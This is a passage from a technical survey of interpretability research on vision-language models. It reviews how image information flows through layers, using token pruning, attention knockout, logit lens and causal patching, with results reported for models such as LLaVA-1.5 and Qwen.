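Endo and colleagues trace this to the language model's rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position in the sequence. The attention score between a query and a key then depends on how far apart they are. Different parts of the vectors rotate at different speeds, so their contributions tend to partly cancel over long distances, and scores tend to shrink. This is reasonable for text, where nearby words are usually the most relevant.

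FastV, as Endo and colleagues run it, ranks image tokens by the attention they receive from the last text token, and this ranking is biased toward the bottom of the image. The image enters the sequence row by row from the top left, so in LLaVA-1.5's 24 × 24 grid, moving one patch to the right brings a token one position closer to the end of the input, while moving one patch down brings it 24 positions closer. If the last text token attends more to nearby tokens, this would explain why the bias is toward the bottom rather than the right.

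When Endo and colleagues left RoPE out of the ranking step and changed nothing else, the average localization score rose from 5.9 to 16.7. Ignoring attention and keeping every second token in each direction, in a uniform grid, gave 28.0. The bias was weaker at layer 8, and from layer 16 onward, removing tokens by FastV's original ranking did little harm on any task.

Scores on the other benchmarks barely fell when FastV discarded the upper part of the picture. The likelier reason is that the questions don't require much detail from the picture. Another possibility is that the text tokens may have copied the relevant information in the first three layers, before FastV discarded anything. To check this, Endo and colleagues recorded which tokens FastV kept, then ran the model again and removed all the others before they entered the language model. Performance was nearly the same, even though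 the text tokens could no longer copy anything from the removed tokens. Copying therefore explains very little of the result at layer 3 of LLaVA-1.5, though it is a good explanation for why the same model still performs well when image tokens are removed at layer 16.

Removing the entire image substantially lowered performance on every task except VizWiz and AI2D, so most of these benchmarks require some of the image. Comparing a model's performance with and without the image is therefore not enough to tell whether a benchmark tests detailed vision.

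*STAR* gives an idea of how much the effect of removing image tokens depends on the layer. It discards 10% of the tokens before they enter LLaVA-1.5-7B and most of the rest at layer 14. With 29 of the 576 tokens left at the end, it scored 59.5% on GQA, compared with 45.7% for FastV with the same number left and 61.9% for the intact model. On ScienceQA, FastV scored 70.2%, higher than both *STAR* (68.9%) and the intact model (69.6%). The two methods also rank tokens differently, so not all of the difference on GQA is due to depth.

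### Tasks that need image tokens in the deep layers

Juncheng Wu and colleagues measured when image tokens stop being useful by looking at them one at a time. For each layer and each token, they compared two probabilities:

information = p(correct answer, with only this image token left) − p(correct answer, with no image tokens left)

For answers of several tokens, they used the first token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average over all image tokens fell to about zero at layer 16 on MME and at layer 24 on TextVQA, and removing the whole image at those layers did no harm. Testing each token alone prevents duplicates elsewhere in the image from hiding its contribution. It could miss information spread over several tokens, such as a word that covers four patches, but the truncation results suggest that this didn't matter much here.

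Newer models use the image tokens through more of their layers, and through nearly all of them when the task is to read text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, could do without the image tokens after about layer 20 on ScienceQA, POPE and MME, but needed them until about layer 27 on TextVQA and another test of reading. In InternVL3.5-8B, which has 36 layers, the corresponding figures were 20 and 34.

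Removing all image tokens can lower accuracy even near the end of the network. Juncheng Wu and colleagues first discarded about half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image tokens at layer 2. Removing the rest at layer 26 gave 76.3% on TextVQA, while keeping a random quarter of the original tokens from layer 25 onward gave 82.7%, not far below the intact model's 85.4%. The last few layers evidently needed some image tokens, but it mattered little which ones.

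*Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares visual tasks layer by layer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For pairs of images, the study replaced one image's tokens with the other's at a given layer and checked whether the answer changed. For counting, the effect peaked at about layer 12, where 87.4% of answers changed. It peaked at layer 18 for locating objects and at layer 22 for reading text. Recognizing objects depended most on early layers but used almost all layers to some extent. These differences depend more on the kind of visual information a question requires than on how much reasoning follows.

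Work on long answers makes the link between hard reasoning and early cliffs look even less likely. Sammani and Deligiannis removed all image tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers of eight models while they wrote out solutions. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers:

| Image tokens removed from | WeMath (mathematics) | LogicVista (logic) | MMStar (mixed) | HallusionBench (visual illusions) |
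|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 72.3 | 50.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| Last 5 layers | 73.1 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| Last 10 layers | 70.5 | 40.0 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| Last 15 layers | 52.1 | 26.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |

Scores fell most on mathematics and logic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if harder reasoning made models finish with the image sooner. Sammani and Deligiannis suggest, in connection with a related experiment, that solving the intermediate steps of such problems requires continued access to the image. The comparison is imperfect because HallusionBench uses yes/no questions, so guessing gets half of them right and its score has less room to fall.

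A related experiment removed the image from every layer, but only after the model had written a certain number of tokens. Removing it after 50 tokens reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's score on LogicVista from 50.9% to 34.4%, while removing it after 200 tokens lowered the score by less than 2 points. The effect at 200 tokens is small partly because many answers are already finished by then. On HallusionBench, for instance, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers averaged 109 tokens.

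A larger model doesn't necessarily stop using image tokens earlier. Removing them from only the last 15 of Qwen3-VL-32B's 64 layers cut its score on LogicVista from 51.6% to 25.7%.

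## What blocking attention between image, question and answer shows

Truncation hides the image from every position at once, so it can't show which positions were still using the image. The final position may have been attending to the image tokens directly, or it may have been receiving image information through the question tokens. Attention knockout tests these connections separately. It blocks only the attention from one group of positions to another in chosen layers, then measures how the answer changes. Mor Geva and colleagues developed it in 2023 to study how text-only models recall facts.

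### How a knockout works

To stop the question tokens from attending to the image in layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5, we can replace their scores for all 576 image tokens with minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. The question tokens then give the image zero weight, and the softmax divides all their attention among the system and question tokens. The image tokens stay in the sequence, and the final position can still attend to them.

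Zhi Zhang and colleagues measure the effect as the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

change = (p2 − p1) / p1 × 100%

Here p1 is the probability in the intact model and p2 is the probability with the connection blocked. If the probability of "Yellow" falls from 0.90 to 0.36, the change is −60%. The model would still answer "Yellow" if no other word had a probability above 0.36, so these percentages don't directly measure lost accuracy.

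The paper's formula for the mask has its indices swapped. As printed, it would stop image tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already prevents. The text describes the direction correctly.

Blocking a question token's attention to the image also amplifies what the token copies from other text, because the softmax redistributes the freed weight. If the image had 60% of the token's attention, the other weights grow by a factor of 2.5, but if it had 3%, they grow by only 3%. Image shares tend to be highest in the first layers, so blocking probably disturbs the model more there, and some of the damage may come from the amplified text instead of the missing image.

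A knockout can also miss information that takes another path. When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the answer position's attention to the question in every layer, accuracy on a yes/no task fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. They explain that the tokens between the question and the answer had already copied the question's content and could pass it on. So a small drop doesn't prove that a source is unimportant. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a large drop doesn't prove that the model normally uses the path either, because the drop measures only the damage from cutting it.

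### What the width of the window does

Blocking a single layer often has little effect, so researchers usually block several neighboring layers at once. Zhi Zhang and colleagues use a window of nine layers centered on the plotted layer. The point at layer 10 on their curves shows the effect of blocking layers 6 to 14, and the point at layer 0 covers only layers 0 to 4 because no layers come before it.

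Blocking attention over a window of layers makes it hard to tell which layer matters. If only layer 0 mattered, the curve would still drop at layers 0 to 4, because those are the layers whose windows include layer 0. Information that enters gradually over several layers could produce the same drop.

The width of the window also changes the size of the effect. In the supplement by Zhi Zhang and colleagues, the largest drop from blocking the final position's attention to the question was roughly 2% with a window of one layer, 8% with five and 60% with fifteen. Fifteen separate losses of 2% would compound to only 26%. The larger drop may be because neighboring layers can make up for one another, or because the model's prediction starts with such a high probability that it barely changes until a lot of evidence is blocked.

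The order of events stayed the same at every window width tested. But as the window grew, the two separate drops from blocking image-to-question attention gradually merged into one. A claim about two stages therefore depends on using a window narrow enough to separate the drops.

### The two-stage account

Zhi Zhang and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, on six types of question from GQA. Some ask the model to choose between two attributes, categories or relations ("Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?"). Others ask where something is, what two objects have in common, or whether certain objects are present. Each type had about 920 questions on average. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, since it is hard to tell what a knockout disrupted if the answer was already wrong.

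These are the main results with a window of nine layers:

| Blocked connection | Where the effect appears | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| Image to question | Around layer 10 | About −21% on four question types, less on the other two |
| Question to final position | Middle layers | Up to about −30% |
| Image to final position | No clear location | Close to zero, with a slight drop for questions about where something is |

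The results suggest that image information follows the text-mediated route, entering the question tokens in the lower layers and passing from them to the final position in the middle layers.

To find out what image information reaches the question tokens, Zhi Zhang and colleagues divided the image patches into those that overlap an object mentioned in the question and the rest. For the question about the door and the bed, the first group contains the patches showing either object. Blocking attention to the other patches accounted for most of the early drop, while blocking attention to the object patches accounted for most of the drop near layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive information about the image as a whole and then the details relevant to the question.

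The second half of that conclusion seems more secure. In the first layers, attention may be spread fairly evenly, so a large group of background patches would receive a lot of weight simply because of its size, and blocking it would disturb the model more. The pattern doesn't seem to depend on a few background patches that might store information about the whole image. When Zhi Zhang and colleagues excluded patches with unusually large vectors, which other research had linked to such information, the pattern didn't change. The excluded patches made up only 3.3 of the 576 on average.

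The evidence for the first stage is weaker in the smaller model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its largest drop from blocking image-to-question attention ranged from roughly 16% to 50%, depending on the question type, and the background patches contributed less than in the 13B model.

The relay isn't just how a language model handles any description of a scene. Zhi Zhang and colleagues gave detailed captions in place of the image to Vicuna-13B, the language model that LLaVA-1.5-13B started from. The final position drew on the captions directly in the lower layers and still drew on the question in the middle layers.

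### When the answer appears

To see when the answer emerges at the final position, Zhi Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to that position's hidden state after each layer. In the middle layers, the probability of the correct answer in lowercase, such as "wood", rose sharply from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. It then fell as the capitalized form, "Wood", became more probable. The model seems to determine the content of a short answer about halfway through its layers and the capitalization later. This timing fits the knockout results, since the lowercase answer's probability rises just after the question tokens have received the visual information and while they are still passing it to the final position.

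It also fits a truncation test on LLaVA-1.6-13B, in which removing all image tokens from the last 20 layers left accuracy on the same six question types intact.

The feed-forward steps also matter in this process. Zhi Zhang and colleagues set the output of either the attention step or the feed-forward step to zero at the question positions for nine consecutive layers, then used the output matrix to find the ten likeliest words at each of these positions in the last layer. Starting at the first layer, removing the feed-forward output reduced the overlap with the original words by about 90%, compared with about 60% for attention. Attention brings the information to the question tokens, but much of its conversion into a form the output matrix can translate happens in the feed-forward steps, which attention maps don't show.

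### Evidence for shallow layers

Yin and colleagues blocked image-to-question attention in either the first or the last five layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They checked how often the model kept its answer and how much its five most probable words overlapped with the original five. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the model's output far more than blocking it in the last five.

Yin and colleagues describe setting the attention weights to zero, rather than changing the scores before the softmax. If they didn't rescale the remaining weights, extra weight on the text can't explain the damage, although the attention output would be smaller than usual. As a control, they blocked the flow from the image to random tokens, which had only a minor effect. This control is weaker evidence if the random tokens came from the whole input, because image tokens make up 77% of the input and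 so most of the random tokens would have been image tokens.

The comparison shows that the first five layers matter more than the last five, but it leaves out the 22 layers in between. Yin and colleagues tested intermediate depths in the 13B model, where they compared blocking attention within the image with blocking image-to-question attention. The logarithm of the ratio of the first effect to the second was about −0.5 in shallow layers and approached 1.2 in deeper ones. If the logarithms are natural, blocking attention within the image had about 0.6 times the effect of blocking image-to-question attention in shallow layers and nearly 3.3 times the effect in deeper ones. But the ratio doesn't give the size of either effect, so it can't show how much visual information the middle layers transfer.

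The experiment and the drop in layers 0 to 4 that Zhi Zhang and colleagues found are together the best causal evidence for convergence in shallow layers. They support convergence in the sense of merging, in which visual information enters the text positions early. They don't show that the heat maps focus on the right region in those layers, or that the model no longer uses the image in later layers.

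### Evidence for middle layers

*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) examined a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, as it described 80 photographs. Attention from the generated tokens to the image was high in layers 0 to 5, fell sharply, and rose moderately in layers 20 to 40. It was concentrated on a few positions unrelated to the picture's content in the early and late layers, but covered several regions in the middle layers.

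They then tested which layers the model needed. A language model listed the objects in the original and altered descriptions. An F1 score then combined the share of original objects that remained with the share of objects in the altered description that were also in the original. A perfect match would score 1, but even nearly unaffected descriptions scored only about 0.8, because it is often unclear what counts as the same object.

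Blocking all attention to the image from layer 40 onward hardly lowered the score. When the model could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of its layers, it still scored between 0.75 and 0.81. This test is more informative than blocking one window at a time because it shows that those layers are enough. This model did not need attention from the question tokens or the answer to the image in the first 20 layers.

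That is hard to reconcile with the 60% drop at the start of LLaVA-1.5-13B. The models differ in size and training, and a probability can fall a lot without changing which objects a description mentions. The amplified text may also hurt one model more than the other. The InternVL2 result is consistent with the experiment mentioned earlier, in which image tokens skipped the first six layers without hurting general performance.

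Kaduri and colleagues also blocked each connection in all layers. When the generated tokens couldn't attend to the image, the descriptions scored 0.4. They still mentioned the main objects but lost details, and the model described an officer's white cap as black. When the question tokens couldn't attend to the image, the score was zero, and the model mostly apologized that it couldn't describe images. The model may need the question tokens to recognize that there is an image at all, in which case the score is weak evidence of how much visual detail those tokens hold.

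When the generated tokens couldn't attend to the image, some objects disappeared from the descriptions. Kaduri and colleagues checked where the tokens had attended for these objects without the block. In the middle layers, attention peaked on the object or within one token of it in almost 73% of cases. So the generated tokens seem to get fine details directly from the image.

In a further test, the model answered new yes/no questions using the states it had stored while describing an image. Its accuracy was 61% with the question tokens alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised accuracy to 81%, close to the 85% with the whole image.

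Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found direct attention to objects in LLaVA-1.5 as well. They wrote 100 questions about particular objects, such as "What is on the bed?", and blocked the final position from attending to the patches showing the object and their immediate neighbors. Relative to the intact model, accuracy was:

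| Blocked layers | Object patches and neighbors | All other image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100% | 88% |
| 5 to 14 | 99% | 100% |
| 11 to 20 | 90% | 97% |
| 15 to 24 | 82% | 96% |
| 21 to 31 | 89% | 98% |
| All | 67% | 82% |

The final position gets object information mainly in the middle-to-late layers. With only 100 questions, the difference between 82% and 90% could be due to chance, but the contrast with the first ten layers probably isn't. Even with the connection blocked everywhere, the model gave two thirds of its usual correct answers, so much of the information must have arrived some other way.

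Neo and colleagues tested whether object information is located at the object's patches by replacing image tokens with an average token at the input to the language model. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbors, about 33 tokens, made 87% of correct answers wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens changed none. Replacing 40 tokens chosen by a gradient-based method made only half of the answers wrong.

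The logit lens suggests why the model might get this information late. As image tokens pass through the layers, their states increasingly resemble words for what they show. For example, Neo and colleagues found the beginnings of the words "sweater" and "diamond" in a patch of a patterned sweater. On average, the tokens matched the object's name best at layer 25.7 of 33 (counting the input as a layer), where 24% of an object's tokens decoded to its name.

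The result seems to conflict with Zhi Zhang and colleagues' finding that direct attention to the image hardly matters, though differences in task and measure may explain this. The 2026 study *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* supports the text-mediated route. It used pairs of images that lead a model to different safety verdicts. Blocking attention from the final position to the image in all layers preserved at least 92% of the difference between the verdicts, while blocking attention to the image from the text after it preserved only 24% to 56%.

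The depth at which object information matters also varies between model families. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked all later tokens from attending to an object's tokens, four layers at a time. Performance fell most when the blocked layers were early to middle ones in LLaVA models and middle to later ones in InternVL models. Differences between models may therefore explain some of the disagreement about shallow convergence.

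### Individual heads

All these experiments block every head of a layer. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which heads matter. They asked ten models to name the main object in a picture, using 200 images that each model had identified correctly.

Blocking one head at a time didn't get them far. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score in 80% of the cases, probably because other heads compensate. So they blocked many heads at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

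predicted score = b + x(1)θ(1) + x(2)θ(2) + … + x(1024)θ(1024)

Each x is 1 if that head can use the image and 0 if it can't. The scaled score is 0 when no head can use the image and 1 when all can. A coefficient θ of 0.05 means the head contributes about 5% of the total effect. The sum of these contributions explained at least 77% of the variation in every model, on average.

They also avoided amplifying the text by replacing the keys and values of the image tokens with average ones, instead of setting the image's attention weights to zero. A head could still attend to the image but got no specific information from it.

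The important heads were mostly in the middle to later layers. How much a head attended to the image did not correlate significantly with how much it contributed. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. At least for this task, the high start of the attention curve doesn't mark the layers that bring in the information the answer needs.

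Kim and colleagues then tested which text tokens receive the image information. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.7% of the remaining score when only three text tokens could attend to the image. These three tokens are part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and they include the final position. The question tokens received almost no image information.

This result may not contradict the two-stage account, because the question was always about "the main object" and so contained no word such as "door" for visual details to attach to. Kim and colleagues also ran this test after keeping only enough of the most important heads to restore 80% of the score. This selection may have removed any early heads that pass general information to the question tokens. The finding does show that text tokens with no meaning of their own can relay information, and that dividing the input only into image, question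 and final position can miss this relay.

### Long answers

Unlike a one-word answer, a caption has a probability for every token, and multiplying these probabilities exaggerates small effects. If a knockout lowers the probability of each of 125 tokens by 5%, the product falls by 99.8%.

Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, correct for this by taking the L-th root of the product, where L is the number of tokens:

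change = [q^(1/L) − p^(1/L)] / p^(1/L) × 100%

Here p is the product of the token probabilities in the intact model and q is the product with the knockout. In the example, the change is now −5%. Taking the root averages the effect over all tokens, so it can hide effects on a few important words. If 10 tokens out of 100 lose 90% of their probability and the rest lose nothing, the change is only −21%.

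They compared three models on questions about text in pictures, captions and charts, again with a window of nine layers. LLaVA-1.5-13B showed the two-stage flow from image to text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a single, later stage, in the middle layers. Llama 3.2-Vision, which brings in the image through separate cross-attention layers, also had a single stage, starting at the first of those layers.

In captioning, direct attention to the image mattered more than in the one-word answers from GQA. All three models continued to use the image directly after visual information had passed into the text. This flow weakened in the last layers of LLaVA-1.5 but continued in the other two models. Convergence in shallow layers followed by independence from the image therefore describes, at best, some models on some tasks.

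Saporita and colleagues also measured the effect on individual words. In Llama 3.2-Vision's answers about charts, blocking image-to-text attention lowered the probability of "examine" by 77% but that of "of" by only 3%. They interpret large drops as strong visual grounding, but "examine" describes nothing in a chart. It tends to appear where many other words would also fit, so any disturbance may lower its probability, whereas grammar often makes "of" nearly certain. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, the probability of "food" dropped by only 1%, which they attribute to stock phrases such as "a plate of food".

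### Decline over layers and decline over text

A model can stop depending on the image past a certain layer, or after writing part of its answer. Curves averaged over all answer tokens combine these two effects.

The chart questions in FG-TRACER are a fairly clean example of the second kind. Blocking image-to-text attention had a substantial effect when Saporita and colleagues examined a complete step-by-step solution, but a much smaller one when they gave the model its finished reasoning and examined only the final answer. The image and the layers were the same in both cases. By the end, the written reasoning already contained the chart information needed for the answer. LLaVA-1.5 still depended somewhat on the image, which the researchers attribute to its weaker reasoning.

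*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) can separate the two declines by varying two settings. One is the layer from which the answer can no longer attend to the image, and the other is the answer token at which the block begins. For example, one could block layers 20 and above for the whole answer, or all layers but only after the fiftieth token. The model can still use the states it computed before the block, including whatever it has already taken from the image.

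The design also counts a knockout only if it blocked some attention. Otherwise, answers that end before the chosen token would make a late block appear to have no effect.

### Video and sound

Models that process video must also relate one moment to another. *Map the Flow* (2025) found that attention between frames mattered most in the early-to-middle layers, and that training on questions about videos had produced this interaction.

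In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) replicated the relay in models that process video and sound together. Using a window of seven layers, they found that video and sound information entered the question tokens in the middle layers and moved from there to the final position in the late layers. When the input contained several separate images and sound clips, the information took parallel routes through whichever relevant tokens came late in the input.

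One of their tests bears on the late rise in attention that Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues tentatively explained with a "retrospective layer". In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the final position's attention to the video jumped at layer 31 and stayed high to the end. The jump came from a few attention sinks, mostly at the first position of a frame. Blocking all text from attending to the video in layers 31 to 35 only changed accuracy from 42.24% to 42.31%, so the renewed attention had no measurable use in this model.

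Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B to choose between two nearly identical descriptions of a video. Blocking attention from one of the descriptions to the video changed 11% to 25% of the choices. Blocking attention from the instruction to the video changed 5% to 9%, and blocking the response's direct attention to the video changed only 3% to 8%. The instruction was always "Choose the correct description", so it makes sense that the models brought in the visual evidence through the descriptions.

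The layer curves from Testa and colleagues can't be read the same way as those from Zhi Zhang and colleagues. Testa and colleagues blocked a connection in all layers at once, then used the logit lens to track the effect across layers. An effect at layer 25 therefore shows where the damage became visible in the predictions, not where the video information would have moved.

*Before It Fades* (2026) instead blocked attention from the final position in one layer at a time, on questions about the order and timing of events. The answer depended most on intermediate layers, and later layers sometimes replaced a correct answer formed there with a wrong one. But the blocking cut the final position off from both the text and the video, so the result can't show how much of the information came directly from the video.

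## Which route the model normally uses

Knockouts have the same limitation as truncation. They show whether a model can answer without a connection, but not whether it uses that connection when nothing is blocked.

This may be why knockout studies have reached different conclusions about whether visual information takes the direct route to the final position or the text-mediated route through the question tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, by Israfel Salazar and colleagues, instead uses causal patching, which leaves all connections open and changes the information they carry.

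### How causal patching works

The method needs pairs of images that give different answers to the same question. One of the datasets consists of colored shapes on a white background. A pair might be a red circle and a red square, both on the left, with the question "What is the shape of the object in the image?" The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the square and store the hidden states.
2. Run it on the circle. At a chosen layer, replace the states of one group of positions (the image tokens, the question tokens or the final position) with the stored states from the same positions.
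3. Let the remaining layers run normally and measure how far the answer has moved toward "square".

The restoration score expresses this movement as a fraction of the largest change one would expect:

restoration = [P(square | circle image, patched) − P(square | circle image)] / [P(square | square image) − P(square | circle image)]

If the probability of "square" is 0.02 for the circle, 0.97 for the square and 0.78 in the patched run, the score is (0.78 − 0.02) / (0.97 − 0.02) = 0.8. Salazar and colleagues limit scores to between 0 and 1 and use only pairs for which the model gets both answers right.

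If patching the question tokens at layer 20 changes the answer to "square", those tokens must have held the shape by that layer and later layers must have used it. If the answer stays "circle", the model relied on the image tokens or on information that other positions had already collected.

Because image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 can't attend to the question, patching all of them at layer 10 is the same as switching to the other picture from layer 11 onward. Unlike truncation, patching doesn't change the number of tokens.

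*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes patching clean states into a corrupted run, which tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behavior, from patching corrupted states into a clean run, which tests whether the clean states were necessary. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two tests can coincide. For example, combining the circle's image tokens with the square's states at all later positions gives the same run whichever picture one starts with. In that case, the curves for the two groups of positions are not independent evidence.

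However, the groups in the study by Salazar and colleagues don't cover every token after the image. The question group excludes the final position and the special tokens that mark whose turn it is.

### Three tasks

Salazar and colleagues tested recognition (what an object is), spatial relations (where it is relative to another object) and localization (where it is in the picture). They used synthetic shapes and photographs. For relations and localization, they mirrored the photographs so that left became right. For recognition, they paired photographs that showed different objects but had the same question, such as "What is the person holding?"

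In one experiment, they replaced the states of the question tokens in every layer, so that the image tokens supported one answer and the question tokens the other. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows image tokens | Answer follows question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
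| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localization | Photographs | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time supported the same conclusion. For recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer, while patching the image tokens had an effect until late in the network. For spatial relations, the effect shifted from the image tokens to the question tokens in the intermediate layers, and then to the final position.

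The switch in localization may come from the other objects in a photograph, since the model may have to find the named object before it can output a position. But the switch could also come from the positions used, because the synthetic pairs move a shape among four positions while the photographs only swap left and right. Adding distractor shapes to the synthetic pictures would test the first explanation.

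The answer format also matters. When the prompt listed the possible shapes instead of asking for a single word, patching the question tokens had a substantial effect on recognition, perhaps because the model matches the shape in the image to the listed words at those tokens. Rewording the question without changing the task or the format left the dominant route unchanged.

InternVL3.5-4B showed much the same pattern with lower scores. The 8B and 32B Qwen3-VL models used the same routes as the 4B version. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, used the text-mediated route for localization even with synthetic images. Its results for synthetic relations mean little because it answered only 28.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

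### Rerouting

Salazar and colleagues also ran knockouts in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Task | Images | Image to final position blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to final position blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
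| Spatial relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Patching shows that the direct route determines the answer, even though it seems irrelevant to recognition from the knockouts alone. The researchers conclude that the model switches to the text-mediated route when the direct one is blocked.

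They tested whether the question tokens hold enough information for this by giving the model an image of random noise and inserting question-token states from a run with the real image. When choosing among the valid answer words, the model answered correctly on all the synthetic tasks. With photographs, it answered 81.9% of recognition questions and about 95% of the others correctly. So the question tokens hold the object's identity, even though the model doesn't use them when they conflict with the image.

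The rerouting might go through the special tokens instead of the question tokens, since the knockouts still let the special tokens attend to the image. Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 passes on the identity of the main object through such tokens. Salazar and colleagues mention this possibility only to explain why blocking attention from the final position to the question has a small effect. Hiding the image from both the question tokens and the final position at once would show how much image information the special tokens carry.

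Patching suggests that LLaVA-1.5 uses the direct route for recognition, but blocking that route lowered accuracy on synthetic shapes by only 0.5 points. Blocking image-to-question attention lowered accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as the model scored without an image.

Patching detects only information that differs between the two pictures, which could explain this result. A circle and a square may both give the question tokens the information that the picture has a single red shape on a white background, and the final position may need this to find the shape. A knockout removes this shared information, while patching leaves it in place. On this reading, the detail that decides the answer takes the direct route, but the model still needs the question tokens.

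Researchers had already seen similar compensation in text-only models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components adjust when an earlier one is removed, so the removal understates that component's importance. It argues that the capacity to compensate exists before anything is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a main circuit and looks for weak components that then become important. In text-only models, such backups usually restore only part of the performance, but Qwen3-VL-4B lost almost no performance on recognition.

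If models reroute, the cliff layer marks only the point from which they can finish without the image tokens, and they may normally keep using those tokens well past that layer.

The route also matters for methods that try to improve answers by raising the final position's attention to the image. Salazar and colleagues point out that these methods act only on the direct route. For spatial relations, it may work better to strengthen the question tokens' attention to the image or the final position's attention to the question, although they didn't test this.

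### Left and right

Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how models handle spatial questions.

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) patched activations between photographs and their mirror images, using questions like "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" Image tokens mattered in early layers and text tokens in later ones. Patching only the object words had an effect in a narrow band of intermediate layers.

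They propose that the model attaches a "spatial ID" to each object's name. To extract it, they placed objects at each position of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the hidden state of the object's name in the question:

ID(position) = average over objects of [state with the object at this position − average state over all positions]

Subtracting the average removes information about the object itself from the state. The researchers then added IDs to the names in real questions to make the model place the objects on the opposite side. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of 64.6% of the judgments, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

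In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Kelly Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trace the dominant spatial information to the image tokens as they come from the vision encoder. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three colored squares and asked for the color of the one next to another. Swapping the image tokens of the left and right squares reliably changed the answer only when the surrounding strips of background were swapped too, and this held at every layer up to 24 of 28. Information about an object's position therefore extends well beyond the patches that show it, which is another reason not to expect a heat map to light up only on the object.

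The language model also has a backup. Removing the position information from the encoder's output lowered accuracy, but not to chance, and the language model built its own position information at the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20.

Salazar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of question. Kang's questions ask for a relation, which the model works out in the question tokens, while Cui's ask for a color, which the model has to recognize as a last step. Another patching experiment by Kelly Cui and colleagues fits this explanation well. Copying states into the final position at layers 20 to 22 transferred the choice of square (such as the third one), and copying them from layer 23 onward transferred the color. The model seems to determine which square the question is about before it retrieves the color.

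The two accounts may also describe successive stages. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Yingjin Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) studied left/right and above/below questions in three models. The most effective place to patch moved from the image tokens to the objects' names in the question and then to the final position. Patching the image tokens also changed the location information at the names. Replacing all the image tokens reversed 51% to 69% of answers, averaged over layers, while replacing only the objects' tokens and strips reversed 5% to 34%. These results support both a widely distributed signal in the image and spatial IDs in the question.

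Information about left and right seems to come from the encoder's position codes, which mark where each patch lies. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Enhao Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored these codes without changing any pixels. Three models then gave the same answer as for a mirrored image on 84% to 93% of left/right questions. Mirroring the horizontal positions inside the language model changed at most 2.8% of answers. The effect of mirroring the encoder's codes partly reflects general disruption, since shifting them by half the image also reversed most answers.

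Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, found that the effect of spatial IDs depends on the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" almost eliminated the immediate effect of the IDs at the object's name in eight of ten models. In some of these models, the same vectors still had an effect at the final position in deeper layers. Part of the loss may be due to timing, because a model told to reason first doesn't name an option right away. When Wang and Xu waited until three of the models were about to answer, the IDs at the object's name again raised the score of the intended option.

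### The depth of the handover

Counting seems to take the direct route. Che and colleagues patched whole groups of tokens in dot-counting experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The image tokens determined the answer until about layer 15 of 28. Their influence then dropped sharply, while the influence of the prompt's last token rose and peaked at layer 23. The question tokens had a negligible effect.

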